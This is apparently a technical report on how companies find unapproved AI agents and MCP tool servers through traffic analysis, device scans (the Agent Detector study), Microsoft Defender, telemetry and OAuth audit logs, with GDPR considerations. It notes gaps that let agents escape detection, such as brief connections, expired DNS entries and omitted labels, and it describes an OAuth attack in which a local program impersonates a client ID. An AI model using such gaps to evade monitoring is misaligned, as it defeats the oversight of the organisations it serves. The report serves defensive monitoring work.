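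A company might be able to use something like AgentPrint to learn which hosted agent an employee is talking to, but not which tool servers the agent contacts. In this study, OpenAI's servers ran the tools, so the tool calls never crossed the link that AgentPrint observed. They affected only the timing and size of the responses sent to the user.

The second result comes from *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers' classifier identified which of ten language models had answered a user. Its balanced accuracy, the recall for each model averaged over all ten, was 97.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. The traffic was between a user and a model, with no agent involved. The researchers hosted the ten open models themselves and sent each one the same 60 prompts in 100 separate sessions.

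The classifier works because a model's reply arrives in many small pieces as it is written, and the size and pace of these pieces depend on the model and the system running it. Features describing bursts of packets were enough alone for 94.2% accuracy. The signal is somewhat fragile. When Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions around the prompts without changing the underlying requests, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5%.

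A separate experiment recorded traffic between agents and their model. A classifier used this traffic to infer which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was working on, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts, with up to 90.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was tested on teams with a different communication structure from those it was trained on. The experiment didn't try to identify tool calls, which would appear in these recordings at most as pauses between calls to the model.

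A call to a tool server gives such classifiers less data, because it is often one short request followed by one short JSON reply, without the long stream of text that distinguishes one model from another. The classifiers also had an easier problem than a security team does. They chose among known agents, models or tasks, with the start and end of each interaction already marked, while a security team has to pick out tool calls from the traffic of backups, video meetings, software updates and thousands of browser tabs.

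*ANT* (2026), a newer dataset, comes closer to what a security team would need. It contains traffic recorded on the user's side while agents alternate between calling a model and using tools, which *ANT* reports is missing from earlier datasets. But *ANT* mainly studies how to infer what an agent is doing from its recorded traffic, and a security team would first have to know that the traffic came from an agent.

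Even a classifier trained for the right link would have drawbacks. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of detection on company devices, notes that this approach requires a place to capture traffic and separate training for each agent and provider, and that it yields only a probability, without identifying the process or user. It also raises a privacy objection that deserves some weight. Traffic analysis can reveal the topics of people's conversations with a model, and a tool meant to find unapproved software should not expose them.

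### Why most alerts about rare traffic are false

A classifier with high accuracy can still be useless if the traffic it is meant to detect is rare. Take a hypothetical million flows, of which 0.1% come from agents, and a detector that finds 90% of the agent flows and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That accuracy would be a respectable research result, but the detector would flag 900 agent flows and 9,990 others, so about 92% of its alerts would be false.

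There are 1,000 agent flows, and the detector finds 900 of them. There are 999,000 other flows, and it flags 9,990. The team receives 10,890 alerts, of which about 8% are correct. In general, if $p$ is the share of flows that come from agents, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

| Share from agents | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
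|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 900 | about 100 | 90% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Balanced accuracy does not show this problem because it weights the rare and common classes equally. The detector in the first row has a balanced accuracy of 94.5%. A detector that correctly classified 97.7% of agent flows and 97.7% of other flows would have a higher balanced accuracy, but its precision on the same traffic would be only about 4%.

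Simple rules based on flow statistics do even worse. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (Nair and Kurup, 2026) cites Cisco measurements in which about 9% of flows to AI models sent more data than they received, compared with about 0.5% of ordinary web flows. If agent flows behaved the same way, a rule that flagged every flow sending more than it received would give 90 true alerts and 4,995 false ones in the example, a precision below 2% despite the eighteenfold difference in rates.

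A team can raise the detector's precision by filtering the traffic first. Suppose it discards every flow with a browser's TLS fingerprint, and this removes 95% of the ordinary flows and none of the agent flows. The original detector would then produce about 500 false alerts alongside its 900 true ones, for a precision of about 64%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the remaining ordinary flows come from scripts and background programs, which are the most likely to resemble agents.

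Waiting for several alerts about the same device and destination is better at removing one-off false alerts than systematic ones. A backup program that triggers one false alert will probably trigger another the next night, since it behaves the same way each time.

### A label in the TLS handshake

Sohail proposes that agents identify themselves instead. An MCP client would include a label such as `mcp/1.0` or `agent/rpc` in the ALPN field of its ClientHello, where browsers already list HTTP/2. A gateway could then recognise the connection before it carries any data, and block, allow or decrypt it. The company would avoid the expense and legal difficulty of decrypting everything.

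It should be possible to introduce the `mcp/1.0` label gradually. A client could offer it first and ordinary HTTP/2 second. A server that doesn't recognize the label would choose HTTP/2, but the gateway would still see the offer. Getting servers to select the label would take more work, because MCP runs on top of HTTP, and the web servers and load balancers in front of a tool server would need to support the new name.

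The most awkward problem is that the label conflicts with ECH, which encrypts the ALPN list along with the server name. If the client put its label only in the encrypted inner message, the gateway could not read it. If the client also put it in the outer message, a café's Wi-Fi operator or an internet provider could tell that someone was using an agent and single out that connection for the kind of analysis AgentPrint performs. A company could turn ECH off on its own devices, but employees would then lose its protection on other networks too.

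The label would also be voluntary, so an employee who wanted to avoid detection could omit it, just as they could omit the MCP version header. It would not identify which tool the agent calls, and an agent calling an ordinary company API would have no reason to send it.

Nair and Kurup propose putting a mark in the packet header, outside TLS, where ECH can't hide it. They want to give agent traffic priority on congested networks, so they worry about other programs posing as agents. In one test, their classifier caught all 20 impostors that behaved like bulk downloads but missed six that copied an agent's pattern. Security teams instead need to find unapproved agents, which would have reason to leave the mark off. The design also relies on trusted software or a trusted gateway to apply the mark, and these agents may use neither.

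Registering an ALPN label is fairly easy because the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the official list, requires only an expert's review. IANA's *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Extensions* (2005), as updated on 18 November 2026, contains no label for MCP. It contains two for N-PAMP, a little-known protocol for messages between agents, and lists the older one as deprecated.

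The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops TLS, has begun discussing agent protocols more broadly. At a meeting in Vienna in July 2026, participants voted 154 to 51 in a non-binding show of hands to form a working group, but 124 to 38 against its proposed initial scope. The IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) show that the discussion was mainly about how agents keep track of context across long interactions, and record no proposal for a handshake label. The related drafts listed on the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page that month included ways to carry MCP over a newer transport, but none had a title that suggested such a label. MCP's maintainers could apply to IANA themselves without waiting for the working group.

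## Finding agents and local tool servers on the device

Unlike a gateway, a security program running on the laptop can tell which program opened a connection and under whose account, and it can find an MCP server that exchanges messages with its agent only over stdio. It doesn't have to decrypt anything, because the operating system keeps lists of processes and connections.

In November 2026 Jeremy Canale and Fabien Soulis tested how much this evidence can show on a Windows laptop. Their paper, *Detecting Shadow AI*, comes with an open-source program called Agent Detector and a small test bench.

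### What an agent leaves on a laptop

The table compares two agents on Canale's workstation. One is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The other is a short Python script that keeps a connection to Anthropic's API and runs commands, as a developer's homemade agent would.

| Evidence | Claude Code | Home-made Python agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | `claude.exe`, in a known install path | Only `python.exe` |
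| Running processes | Starts `cmd.exe` and `powershell.exe` | Starts `cmd.exe` |
| Connections | Anthropic's API | Anthropic's API |
| Installed packages | An editor extension, an npm package and a launcher script | None |
| Configuration | Folders in the user's profile | None |
| History | Recent changes in its project-history folder | None of its own |

The script has no installer or product name, so it does not appear in a software inventory. While it runs, a scanner can find its connection and its shell, the program that executes its commands. After it stops, Windows may still have a record that `python.exe` ran, but any other Python program could leave the same record. Windows keeps these records in the Background Activity Moderator and the Prefetch folder. On the laptop in the study, a scanner needed administrator rights to read either.

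MCP servers leave another kind of trace. The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026), which promotes a scanner from the security company Bitdefender, notes that an MCP server usually arrives as a configuration entry and not as an installation. Cursor, for example, reads a file called `mcp.json` in the user's profile, which might contain this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "npx",
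      "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem", "C:\\Work"]
    },
    "tickets": { "url": "https://tools.example.com/api" }
  }
}
```

The first entry starts a local server that can read a folder, and this file may be the easiest way to discover that server. The second entry points to a remote server with an ordinary address that a search for `mcp` in the gateway's logs would miss.

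The configuration file shows which servers the agent can use, but an entry may not have been used for months. A scanner can also miss entries, because many clients read a second configuration file inside each project's folder. The tested version of Agent Detector read only the files in the user's profile. Teams that already collect process records can also search them. The security vendor Akto's guide *Deploy via Microsoft Defender* includes a query for devices whose process records refer to `mcp.json` or similar files.

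Leftover files and background services can also give a false picture of agent use. An early version of Agent Detector reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line agent on a machine where nobody had installed it, because a component of the VS Code editor now also uses the agent's folder, `~/.copilot`. On the same machine, two background services belonging to Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex app counted as active whether or not anyone was using the apps. A company that counted these services as users would overstate how many people work with agents.

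### Behavioural twins

Security software often catches unknown malware by its behaviour. Canale and Soulis argue that a detector can't identify agents by behaviour alone, even though an agent's pattern of contacting a remote service, running a command, and contacting the service again seems distinctive.

They describe a running program $p$ by two sets of features:

$$x(p) = (\beta(p), \iota(p))$$

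A program's behaviour includes the processes it starts and the number, timing and size of its connections. Its identity includes the names of the product, its publisher and the services it contacts. If an agent and a program that isn't an agent have the same behaviour but different identities, a detector that uses only behaviour must give them the same result. It will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the other program.

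For example, a script might contact a model every five seconds and run a command each time. Replacing the model's address with that of PyPI, the public index of Python packages, would make it an ordinary automation script with the same processes and connection pattern. A rule that ignores the destination can't distinguish the two scripts.

Canale and Soulis call the argument trivial, and logically it is, but its practical importance depends on how many ordinary programs resemble agents. A developer's laptop runs many such programs. The command `npm install`, which adds JavaScript packages, downloads files over encrypted connections and runs installation scripts in a shell. Code editors keep connections open while the developer runs commands in a built-in terminal.

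A behavioural detector might still separate real agents from real automation by measuring how soon a command follows a model's reply. The reply arrives as a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command soon after the stream ends. Canale and Soulis leave that test to future work.

Exact twins are probably also rarer in practice than on their test bench. The synthetic agents send the same harmless command whatever the service replies, so changing the address leaves everything else the same. A real agent connected to a package index would receive no instructions and would soon stop or fail. Day to day, the security team mostly has to deal with near-twins, such as `npm install`.

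### How Agent Detector reaches a finding

Agent Detector therefore starts with identity and considers behaviour afterwards. It runs two minutes after each login and then every hour, using a catalog of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model services and related hosts. For the home-made Python agent, a scan goes roughly like this:

1. The scan lists the running processes and open connections, and finds that `python.exe` has a connection to a certain numeric address.
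2. It compares the address with ranges that providers reserve for their own services. Anthropic publishes such a range, and the address falls inside it. For most providers, the scan has to consult the laptop's DNS cache, a temporary store of recently looked-up names, to see whether a known model service recently had that address.
3. It marks `python.exe` as connected to a model. It skips browsers at this step, because the web gateway already covers chatbots that people use in a browser.
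4. It checks whether the process has started a shell or another interpreter, directly or through a child process. Here it finds `cmd.exe` and reports a probable agent.
5. It combines this with any configuration, installed packages and history, checks the list of approved tools, and produces one finding for each tool and user.

Each finding also has a confidence level. A connection to Anthropic's reserved range has medium confidence, which is enough by itself to trigger a warning. A match through the DNS cache has low confidence because the address may belong to a content-delivery network, a shared set of servers that hosts many unrelated sites. The scan must then also find a shell to trigger a warning.

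An agent that mainly uses remote tool servers sends web requests from within its own process and may never start a shell, so it may not meet the shell requirement. If it doesn't, and its model provider uses a shared network, Agent Detector will give it only low confidence and raise no warning, unless the tool identifies the product in some other way.

Other rules cover agents with no connection to an outside model. The scan looks for programs that run a model on the laptop, settings that direct an agent to an unknown model service, and commands that typically start an MCP server. It attributes each MCP server to the nearest parent process that is connected to a model. During the tests, an AI coding agent was running the bench, so the detector attributed one of the test servers to that agent, and Canale and Soulis had to change how the bench started its processes.

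### Results on the test bench

The bench contained 12 synthetic agents and 9 ordinary workloads. Three of the workloads were exact twins of agents, five were developer tasks such as `npm install`, and one was a loop of commands that inherited an AI-related setting. The agents contacted real model services with an invalid key, so they received no model responses. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one workstation and counted a program as detected if the detector flagged it in most runs.

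The researchers compared Agent Detector with three simpler rules. One recognised AI products by their program file names. The other two were behavioural and looked for a process with a connection on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and a shell among its children or grandchildren. The narrower rule checked only interpreters, such as Python, while the broader one checked any process.

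| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Ordinary workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision (95% interval) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program names | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.00 |
| Interpreter with connection and shell | 9 | 4 | 0.69 (0.39–0.91) | 0.75 |
| Any process with connection and shell | 10 | 4 | 0.71 (0.42–0.92) | 0.83 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 (0.74–1.00) | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. They missed an agent that used a local model and had no outside connection, and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The name rule found nothing because none of the synthetic agents was a product.

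Agent Detector's perfect score doesn't show that it is better than the other detectors, because the intervals overlap. Zero false alarms among nine workloads is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about a third, and that bound assumes the nine are a random sample of what employees run, which they aren't.

Five of the test cases also helped shape the detector. Version 0.3.0 wrongly flagged the loop with the inherited setting, and version 0.3.1 missed all four agents whose providers used shared networks. Canale and Soulis corrected both faults and reran the bench. Without those five cases, the detector still finds all 8 remaining agents and flags none of the 8 other workloads, but the lower end of the interval for precision drops to about 0.63.

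The definition of success is also generous. For two of the 12 agents, Agent Detector established only that a program was connected to a model. It raised the same kind of finding for a test script that called a model but had no tools, so the script wasn't an agent by the paper's definition. Canale and Soulis put this script in a separate group of three "AI components", all of which Agent Detector flagged, and left the group out of the precision figures. If the three counted as false alarms, Agent Detector's precision would be 0.80, and the precision of the two behavioural rules, which each flagged one of the three, would drop to 0.64 and 0.67.

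In a small test on commercial products, Agent Detector's results on Canale's workstation matched those of a separate inventory script in all nine cases, including one tool that should have been absent. This is encouraging, but the script consulted much the same sources, so both could miss the same tools. A scan took about 154 milliseconds, so scan time is unlikely to prevent a company from running it every hour.

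The bench is good evidence that knowing the remote service removes a kind of false alarm that simple behavioural rules can't avoid. It gives little indication of how many false alarms a company with 5,000 laptops would get.

### What an hourly scan misses

Every scan on the bench ran within seconds of an agent starting, when its traces were fresh. Two further experiments measured what happens later.

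In the first test, an agent kept one connection open to each of four providers on shared networks while the detector scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes. The connections stayed open throughout, but the providers' names disappeared from the DNS cache, OpenAI's within a minute and the other three after two to five minutes. No scan identified a connection after 295 seconds. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that opens one connection in the morning and keeps it until lunch. A long connection to Anthropic remains identifiable because Anthropic's reserved address range doesn't expire.

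The second experiment used an agent that called Anthropic's API every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. The detector scanned it 40 times at random intervals and found it in 15 scans, or 38% (95% interval 23% to 54%). The connection was open in 18 scans, only slightly more than the number in which the detector found the agent. The detector saw the connection and a shell together in only four scans, and it would need to see both to detect an agent whose provider is on a shared network.

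Repeated scans help if the agent keeps running. If each hourly scan had an independent 38% chance of finding the agent, eight scans over a working day would find it at least once about 98% of the time. If the agent ran for only two of those hours, the chance would fall to about 61%. With a 10% chance per scan (four detections in 40 scans), eight scans would find it about 57% of the time. These are rough figures from one artificial agent, but they suggest that an inventory built up over several weeks will be much more complete than any single scan.

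Agent Detector also misses agents that run too briefly for any scan to catch, that reach a model through a service it can't identify, or that run in virtual machines, containers or the cloud.

A more basic limit is that Agent Detector doesn't monitor an agent's calls to tool servers. It finds agents mainly by their connections to models. Its catalog includes a few hosts that offer MCP servers, but it would ignore a connection from `python.exe` to `tools.example.com`. In the earlier example of an agent requesting overdue invoices from the billing system, the detector could report a probable agent on the employee's laptop, but it would not record the request. The team would have to match the finding with gateway or API log entries for the same device at about the same time.

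### Microsoft Defender's list of known agents

Companies that already use Microsoft Defender for Endpoint may have a similar inventory without installing anything new. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) announced on 29 October that Defender could discover local agents and their configured MCP servers on Windows and macOS. Defender finds supported agents by observing their activity and records each agent's name, version, device and user. For an MCP server, the record may include its address or the command that starts it.

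Defender's coverage has grown quickly. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) announced the preview in June with more than 20 types of agent. The October release supported more than 50 agents and MCP servers. *Defender AI Agent Discovery* (Digital Matters, 2026) quotes a Microsoft figure of more than 60 agents in mid-November, which also includes discovery by Global Secure Access, Microsoft's network product. These numbers count the products Microsoft recognises and can't show what share of a company's agents Defender finds.

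The main limitation is also the list of supported products, which doesn't include home-made agents. As Canale and Soulis read it, Microsoft's documentation describes no way to find them. This may not matter much to a company mainly worried about employees installing Claude Code or Cursor.

According to Microsoft's preview documentation, Defender counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders on one laptop appears once. The inventory also records whether an agent has permission to act without asking each time, which helps in deciding whom to contact first. Microsoft's sample query "Map AI agents to users" could mislead an investigator because it lists everyone with credentials on the device where an agent runs. On a shared machine, that could include somebody who has never opened the agent.

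Microsoft has started to connect device findings with network traffic. Its Shadow AI feature, described on an August preview page (Microsoft (2026)), covers seven named agents and can show how many hosts an agent contacted, how many requests it made, and how much data it sent. These traffic figures require Global Secure Access. They could reveal an agent that suddenly sends far more data than usual, but request counts don't identify which tools the agent called.

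### Continuous telemetry

A company can also record events as they happen. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool for Windows, can record each new process, each network connection, and each DNS lookup together with the process that made it. A rule could flag a process that looks up a known model service and then starts a shell.

This applies the same principle as Agent Detector but doesn't depend on the DNS cache or the timing of a scan, so it should catch short-lived agents and ones that keep a single connection open for hours. The same log would show that `python.exe` connected to `tools.example.com`, which an analyst needs to explain an unfamiliar entry in the gateway's log. Canale and Soulis recommend continuous telemetry as a complement but did not test it, so there is no comparable figure for its false alarms.

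| Question | Agent Detector | Defender's local discovery | Continuous telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it look? | After login, then hourly | When a supported agent is active | All the time |
| Can it find a home-made agent? | Yes, while its link to a model is identifiable | No | Yes, with a suitable rule |
| Can it list configured MCP servers? | Those in the user's profile | Those of supported agents | No, only the processes and connections they cause |
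| Does it record connections to tool servers? | Mostly no | Only as traffic counts, with another product | Yes, by process and host |

Telemetry costs more to store and search. It also records much that is unrelated to agents, including every program an employee opens and many of the websites they visit.

### Telling employees about the scan

When Agent Detector finds an unapproved tool, it opens a window that lists the user's tools, marks which are approved, and links to the company's AI policy. The window has no close button, and its only button doesn't work until the user ticks a box. The detector then logs which version of the text the user accepted. It shows the window again after every scan as long as the unapproved tool remains, so accepting the notice doesn't exempt the tool.

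Microsoft's discovery is silent. Canale and Soulis quote its deployment guidance, which says that scans "run silently on managed devices; end users are not notified or affected". (Defender's separate runtime protection can notify the user when it blocks an agent's action.)

The notice seems the better default for employees who installed a coding assistant in good faith and have never read the AI policy. But Canale and Soulis haven't tested it on employees, and if the window returns every hour, people could easily start clicking through it without reading. The log entry doesn't prove that anyone read the text, because any program running under the user's account could create the same entry. Canale and Soulis recommend a silent pilot first, so that a company can find false alarms before it interrupts anyone.

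False alarms may soon have more serious consequences. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview feature in Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, that marks a laptop as noncompliant if it has an unapproved agent. Microsoft's access rules can then block the laptop from company data. Affected employees should at least be able to find out which program caused the block and how to challenge a mistake.

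### What the scan may collect

A scanner can identify an agent without reading anyone's conversations. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or file contents. It records that an access key exists without storing the key's value, and it keeps only the host from a model service's address. The Hacker News reports a similar limit for Bitdefender's product.

Agent Detector collects more than tool names. A sample finding in the paper includes the program's full command line, with a path through the user's Documents folder. Such a path can easily contain the name of a client, a colleague or a confidential project. According to *AI Discovery*, Cisco's documentation for a comparable scanner, that scanner's on-demand report leaves out full paths, and other companies could reasonably do the same. Hourly scans, at eight a day over 220 working days, could also leave 1,760 timestamped records about one employee,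 enough to show when that person usually works with an agent.

European data-protection law treats this detection as employee monitoring. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for it, and Canale and Soulis suggest using the company's legitimate interest in protecting its systems. Public authorities can't use that basis for their official tasks. Consent is a poor alternative because employees can rarely refuse an employer freely. If an employee clicks "I accept" in the detector's window, that shows at most that the company informed them.

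The GDPR also requires the company to collect only the data it needs for its purpose and to tell employees about the collection. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to employees' rights, the company must first carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. The paper advises companies to assume that an hourly scan of every laptop needs one.

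In France, an employer must also tell employees about a monitoring device before it collects information about them, and a company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before introducing one. A window that appears after the first detection is too late to meet the duty to inform employees, but a silent scan could meet it if the company had properly explained the scan beforehand. The French data protection authority also generally regards permanent surveillance as excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would work, which could be a problem for continuous telemetry in particular.

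The paper applies these rules only to device scans, but the GDPR applies regardless of the technique, so the rules also cover TLS inspection at the gateway. Inspection is harder to justify if its only purpose is to find agents. The gateway can't identify MCP requests in advance, so it may process private messages, passwords and medical information, some of it about people outside the company who have never seen its monitoring policy.

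A company can reduce the intrusion by limiting what it keeps. For an inventory of MCP traffic, the gateway could log the user, host, time, protocol version and operation, and discard the body. The company should be more cautious with tool arguments and with headers that can contain file paths or personal details. The usual exemptions for banking and medical sites also help.

The company would still have to explain why it needs to decrypt traffic. If a device scan already finds most of the agents on its laptops, decrypting every employee's traffic to find the rest may be hard to defend as proportionate. A company that already inspects traffic for malware has less new intrusion to justify, but looking for agents is a new purpose. The company should add it to its employee notice and impact assessment before turning on the MCP rules.

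## Tracing calls through tokens, accounts and API logs

Suppose Ana, who works in customer support, uses her own phone to ask a hosted assistant to open a ticket for a customer. The agent runs in the AI provider's data centre and calls the company's ticketing system from there. The request doesn't pass through the company's gateway or laptops, so the methods described so far would miss it. But the ticketing system requires a credential, and the systems that issue and check credentials usually keep records.

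These records also help trace plain API calls from an agent on a company laptop, such as the earlier request for overdue invoices, because the access token in the request belongs to an account.

### How an application gets a token

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. Model Context Protocol's blog describes the sequence that MCP uses. If Ana connects an application called Desk Assistant to the ticketing system, it goes like this:

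1. Desk Assistant sends Ana to the authorization server, which handles logins and issues tokens.
2. Ana logs in and sees a consent screen with the application's name and the access it wants.
3. She approves, and the server sends her browser back to Desk Assistant with a code.
4. Desk Assistant exchanges the code for an access token and stores it.
5. Desk Assistant attaches the token to each request it sends to the ticketing system.

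Each kind of access is called a scope, and a scope might let an application read tickets but not delete them. The application also has a client ID, which distinguishes it from others. When Ana approves the request, the authorization server can record her name, the client ID, the scopes and the time, even if Desk Assistant runs in someone else's cloud.

### One support ticket under three credentials

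An agent can create the same ticket with Ana's token, with a service account that several programs share, or with an identity of its own. A simplified audit log might record the three cases like this:

```json
{"time": "14:02:11", "action": "ticket.create",
 "user": "ana", "client_id": "desk-assistant"}

{"time": "14:02:11", "action": "ticket.create",
 "user": "svc-support"}

{"time": "14:02:11", "action": "ticket.create",
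 "user": "ana", "agent_id": "ticket-agent-7"}
```

When Desk Assistant uses Ana's token, the log can record both Ana and the application. Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* gives the message format for such a call as `{app_name} called {method_name} on behalf of {actor}`. This entry shows that Desk Assistant sent the request, but not whether Ana pressed a button in it or its model generated the call to create the ticket. If the ticketing system doesn't record the client ID, the entry contains only Ana's name, and her agent's work looks the same as her own. An agent that operates Ana's browser is even harder to identify, because it uses her logged-in session.

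When an agent opens a ticket for Ana through the service account `svc-support`, the log entry names the account but doesn't show that she asked for the ticket. A nightly import script might use the same account. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* describes a partial remedy. GitHub records a hash of the token used for each API action, so an investigator can find every action taken with a given token. The hash can't distinguish between programs that share a token, so giving each program its own is a simple improvement.

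An identity issued to the agent gives the clearest record. Red Canary, a security company, describes three ways to use one in Entra ID, Microsoft's service for employee logins. The agent can act autonomously, have its own user account, or act on behalf of a person. Red Canary explains that an agent acting on behalf of a person gets only the access that both its own permissions and the person's roles allow. If Ana can delete tickets but the agent can't, the agent still can't delete them when it works for her.

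| Credential | What a good log records | Can an investigator tell the agent from its user? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's delegated token | Ana, the application, the scopes and the action | Only if the log names the application and Ana doesn't also use it by hand |
| Shared service account or API key | The account and the action | Yes, but the user is missing and other programs may use the same account |
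| The agent's own identity | The agent, the action and, when it acts for her, Ana | Yes, if the ticketing system keeps the agent's identity |

### What Microsoft, Google and GitHub record

Microsoft marks agents in Entra's audit log with a field called `agentType`. An individual agent identity has the value `agenticAppInstance`, and an agent's user account has `agentIDuser`. Another field, `blueprintId`, links an agent to the template it came from, so a team can find every agent built from the same template.

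Entra gives ordinary users and applications the value `notAgentic`, which means only that nobody registered the identity as an agent. A home-made agent will also show as `notAgentic` if its developer registers it as an ordinary application or lets it use the developer's own login.

Entra's sign-in logs have an "Is Agent" filter, but agent sign-ins can appear in any of four logs: interactive users, non-interactive users, service principals (the identities that applications use) and managed identities (which Microsoft's cloud manages for software). The older view contains only interactive users, so it can miss agent sign-ins. Scripts that read the audit log need to send the request header `Prefer: include-unknown-enum-members` to receive the value `agentIDuser`.

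Entra's logs cover sign-ins and changes to the company's directory. If Ana's agent signs in through Entra and creates a ticket in another company's ticketing system, Entra may identify the agent while the ticketing system records only Ana. The team then has to match the entries by user, application and time, which is difficult if Ana is using the ticketing system herself around the same time.

Google Workspace, Google's office software for companies, can log which application made an API call, its client ID and the method it called. *OAuth log events* also lists a true-or-false field, "By an agent", along with the agent's name, ID and product. The product field currently works only for flows built in Google Workspace Studio, though Google says it will support more agents later. For now, "False" is weak evidence that no agent was involved. Google also limits API call events to certain editions,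 including Enterprise Plus, so other customers may see that Ana authorised Desk Assistant but not what it did afterwards.

GitHub's log for its own Copilot agent comes closest to what an investigator needs. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, each entry includes `actor_is_agent`, the person who started the work, and an identifier for the agent session if there was one. The log goes back 180 days. If a developer gives another company's agent a personal access token instead, the log should list the agent's actions under the developer's name, with the token's type and scopes. The token details show that an action wasn't made through GitHub's website, but they don't distinguish an agent from an ordinary script.

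In a public preview, some large GitHub customers can also stream the bodies of Copilot requests and responses to their own systems, with up to 1 MB in each record. These records could show why an agent took an action, but the company would be storing employees' exchanges with the model, so the privacy concerns about reading tool arguments also apply.

### An inventory from consent grants

A team can start its inventory with the applications employees have already authorised. According to Google, a Workspace administrator can review the apps that have accessed Google data and the apps employees have asked for. GAT Labs, a vendor of Workspace security tools, notes that the console shows each app's users, its scopes and the Google services it requested. Google says details usually appear 24 to 48 hours after an employee authorises an app, so the list may be out of date during an incident.

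The export might look like this after the team adds last-use dates from the activity logs:

| Application | Client ID | Users | Scopes | Last use | What the team still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk Assistant | `client-4471` | 41 | Read mail, create tickets | Today | Whether a model chooses its actions |
| Calendar Sync | `client-2098` | 310 | Read and change calendars | Today | Whether the vendor has added an agent |
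| Meeting Helper | `client-8832` | 1 | Read all files | Five months ago | Whether the employee still needs it |
| Desk Assistant | `client-9015` | 2 | Read and delete all files | Yesterday | Why another client uses this name |

The list should have one row for each client ID, because anyone can name an application Desk Assistant. Grouping the rows by name would merge the two Desk Assistants, and the team might overlook the one that can delete files.

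A published client ID can also help a company check whether an attack affects it. The blog post *Your Google Workspace Has Hundreds of OAuth Grants* describes a breach at Vercel, a web hosting company. Attackers compromised the AI tool Context.ai and used its Google Workspace application to get into a Vercel employee's account. Once the application's client ID was published, other administrators could search their own lists for it and revoke the application's access.

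An ordinary grant doesn't show whether an application is an agent. Calendar Sync may have copied appointments for years before its vendor added a model that reschedules meetings, possibly without changing the client ID or scopes. The team has to compare the list of applications with a catalogue of known AI products and ask vendors or employees about the rest. Applications that can change or delete data are a sensible place to start.

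An alert for new client IDs can keep the list current. detection.fyi's *First Time Seen Google Workspace OAuth Login from Third-Party Application* describes such a rule, which fires only when the grant includes at least one identity or sign-in scope, such as `openid`. An agent that requests only calendar access might not trigger it. A team that cares more about agents than about stolen logins could remove that condition and accept more alerts.

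Last-use dates help the team find access that nobody needs. According to Token Security, a vendor, 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" had never been used since their creation but still had active credentials. This figure comes from an article that a commercial partner wrote for The Hacker News. The article doesn't include the number of chatbots or companies covered, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere. Still, an inventory based only on recent activity would miss unused chatbots with active credentials.

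API keys need a separate search, because an employee can often create one in an application's settings and paste it into an agent without seeing a consent screen. The team has to list the keys in each application and find each key's owner.

### How MCP clients get their names

Client IDs are useful for an inventory only if they stay the same, and many MCP clients' IDs have not. Under dynamic client registration, a client that connects to a new server registers itself and receives a new ID. Claude Desktop, for example, gets one registration on a person's Windows machine and another on their Mac, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. An administrator may see hundreds or thousands of records for the same application.

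The July 2026 version of MCP deprecates this method. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) tells clients to use an ID that they registered with the server in advance, if they have one. Otherwise they should use a web address as their client ID, if the server supports it:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://desk.example.com/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Desk Assistant",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://localhost:3000/callback"]
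}
```

The address points to this short document, called a Client ID Metadata Document. The authorization server should fetch the document and must then check that its `client_id` matches the address exactly. The server must also check that the document lists the redirect URI where the client would receive its authorization code.

If 300 employees each use Desk Assistant on two computers, dynamic registration could create 600 client IDs for the application at a single authorization server. With a Client ID Metadata Document, the application has one ID, a URL that is the same at every authorization server that accepts it, so the team can search several companies' logs for a single address. Carleton and Parecki (2025), in *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents*, add that a server can choose to accept only clients from domains it trusts, which is much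 better than trusting whatever name the client gives.

The new ID can still be wrong for programs that run on a laptop. Carleton and Parecki describe an attack in which a malicious program gives Desk Assistant's address as its own client ID and listens on the local port that Desk Assistant normally uses. Ana sees Desk Assistant's name on the consent screen and approves. The malicious program then receives the code, and the log attributes its requests to Desk Assistant. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, metadata documents can't prevent this by themselves. The specification recommends an extra warning for clients that use only local addresses.

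Signed statements from the application's maker would make the attack harder, according to the blog. Desk Assistant's servers would authenticate Ana and issue a short-lived signature for the authorization server to check. Carleton and Parecki warn that an attacker could still relay requests to the service that issues the signatures.

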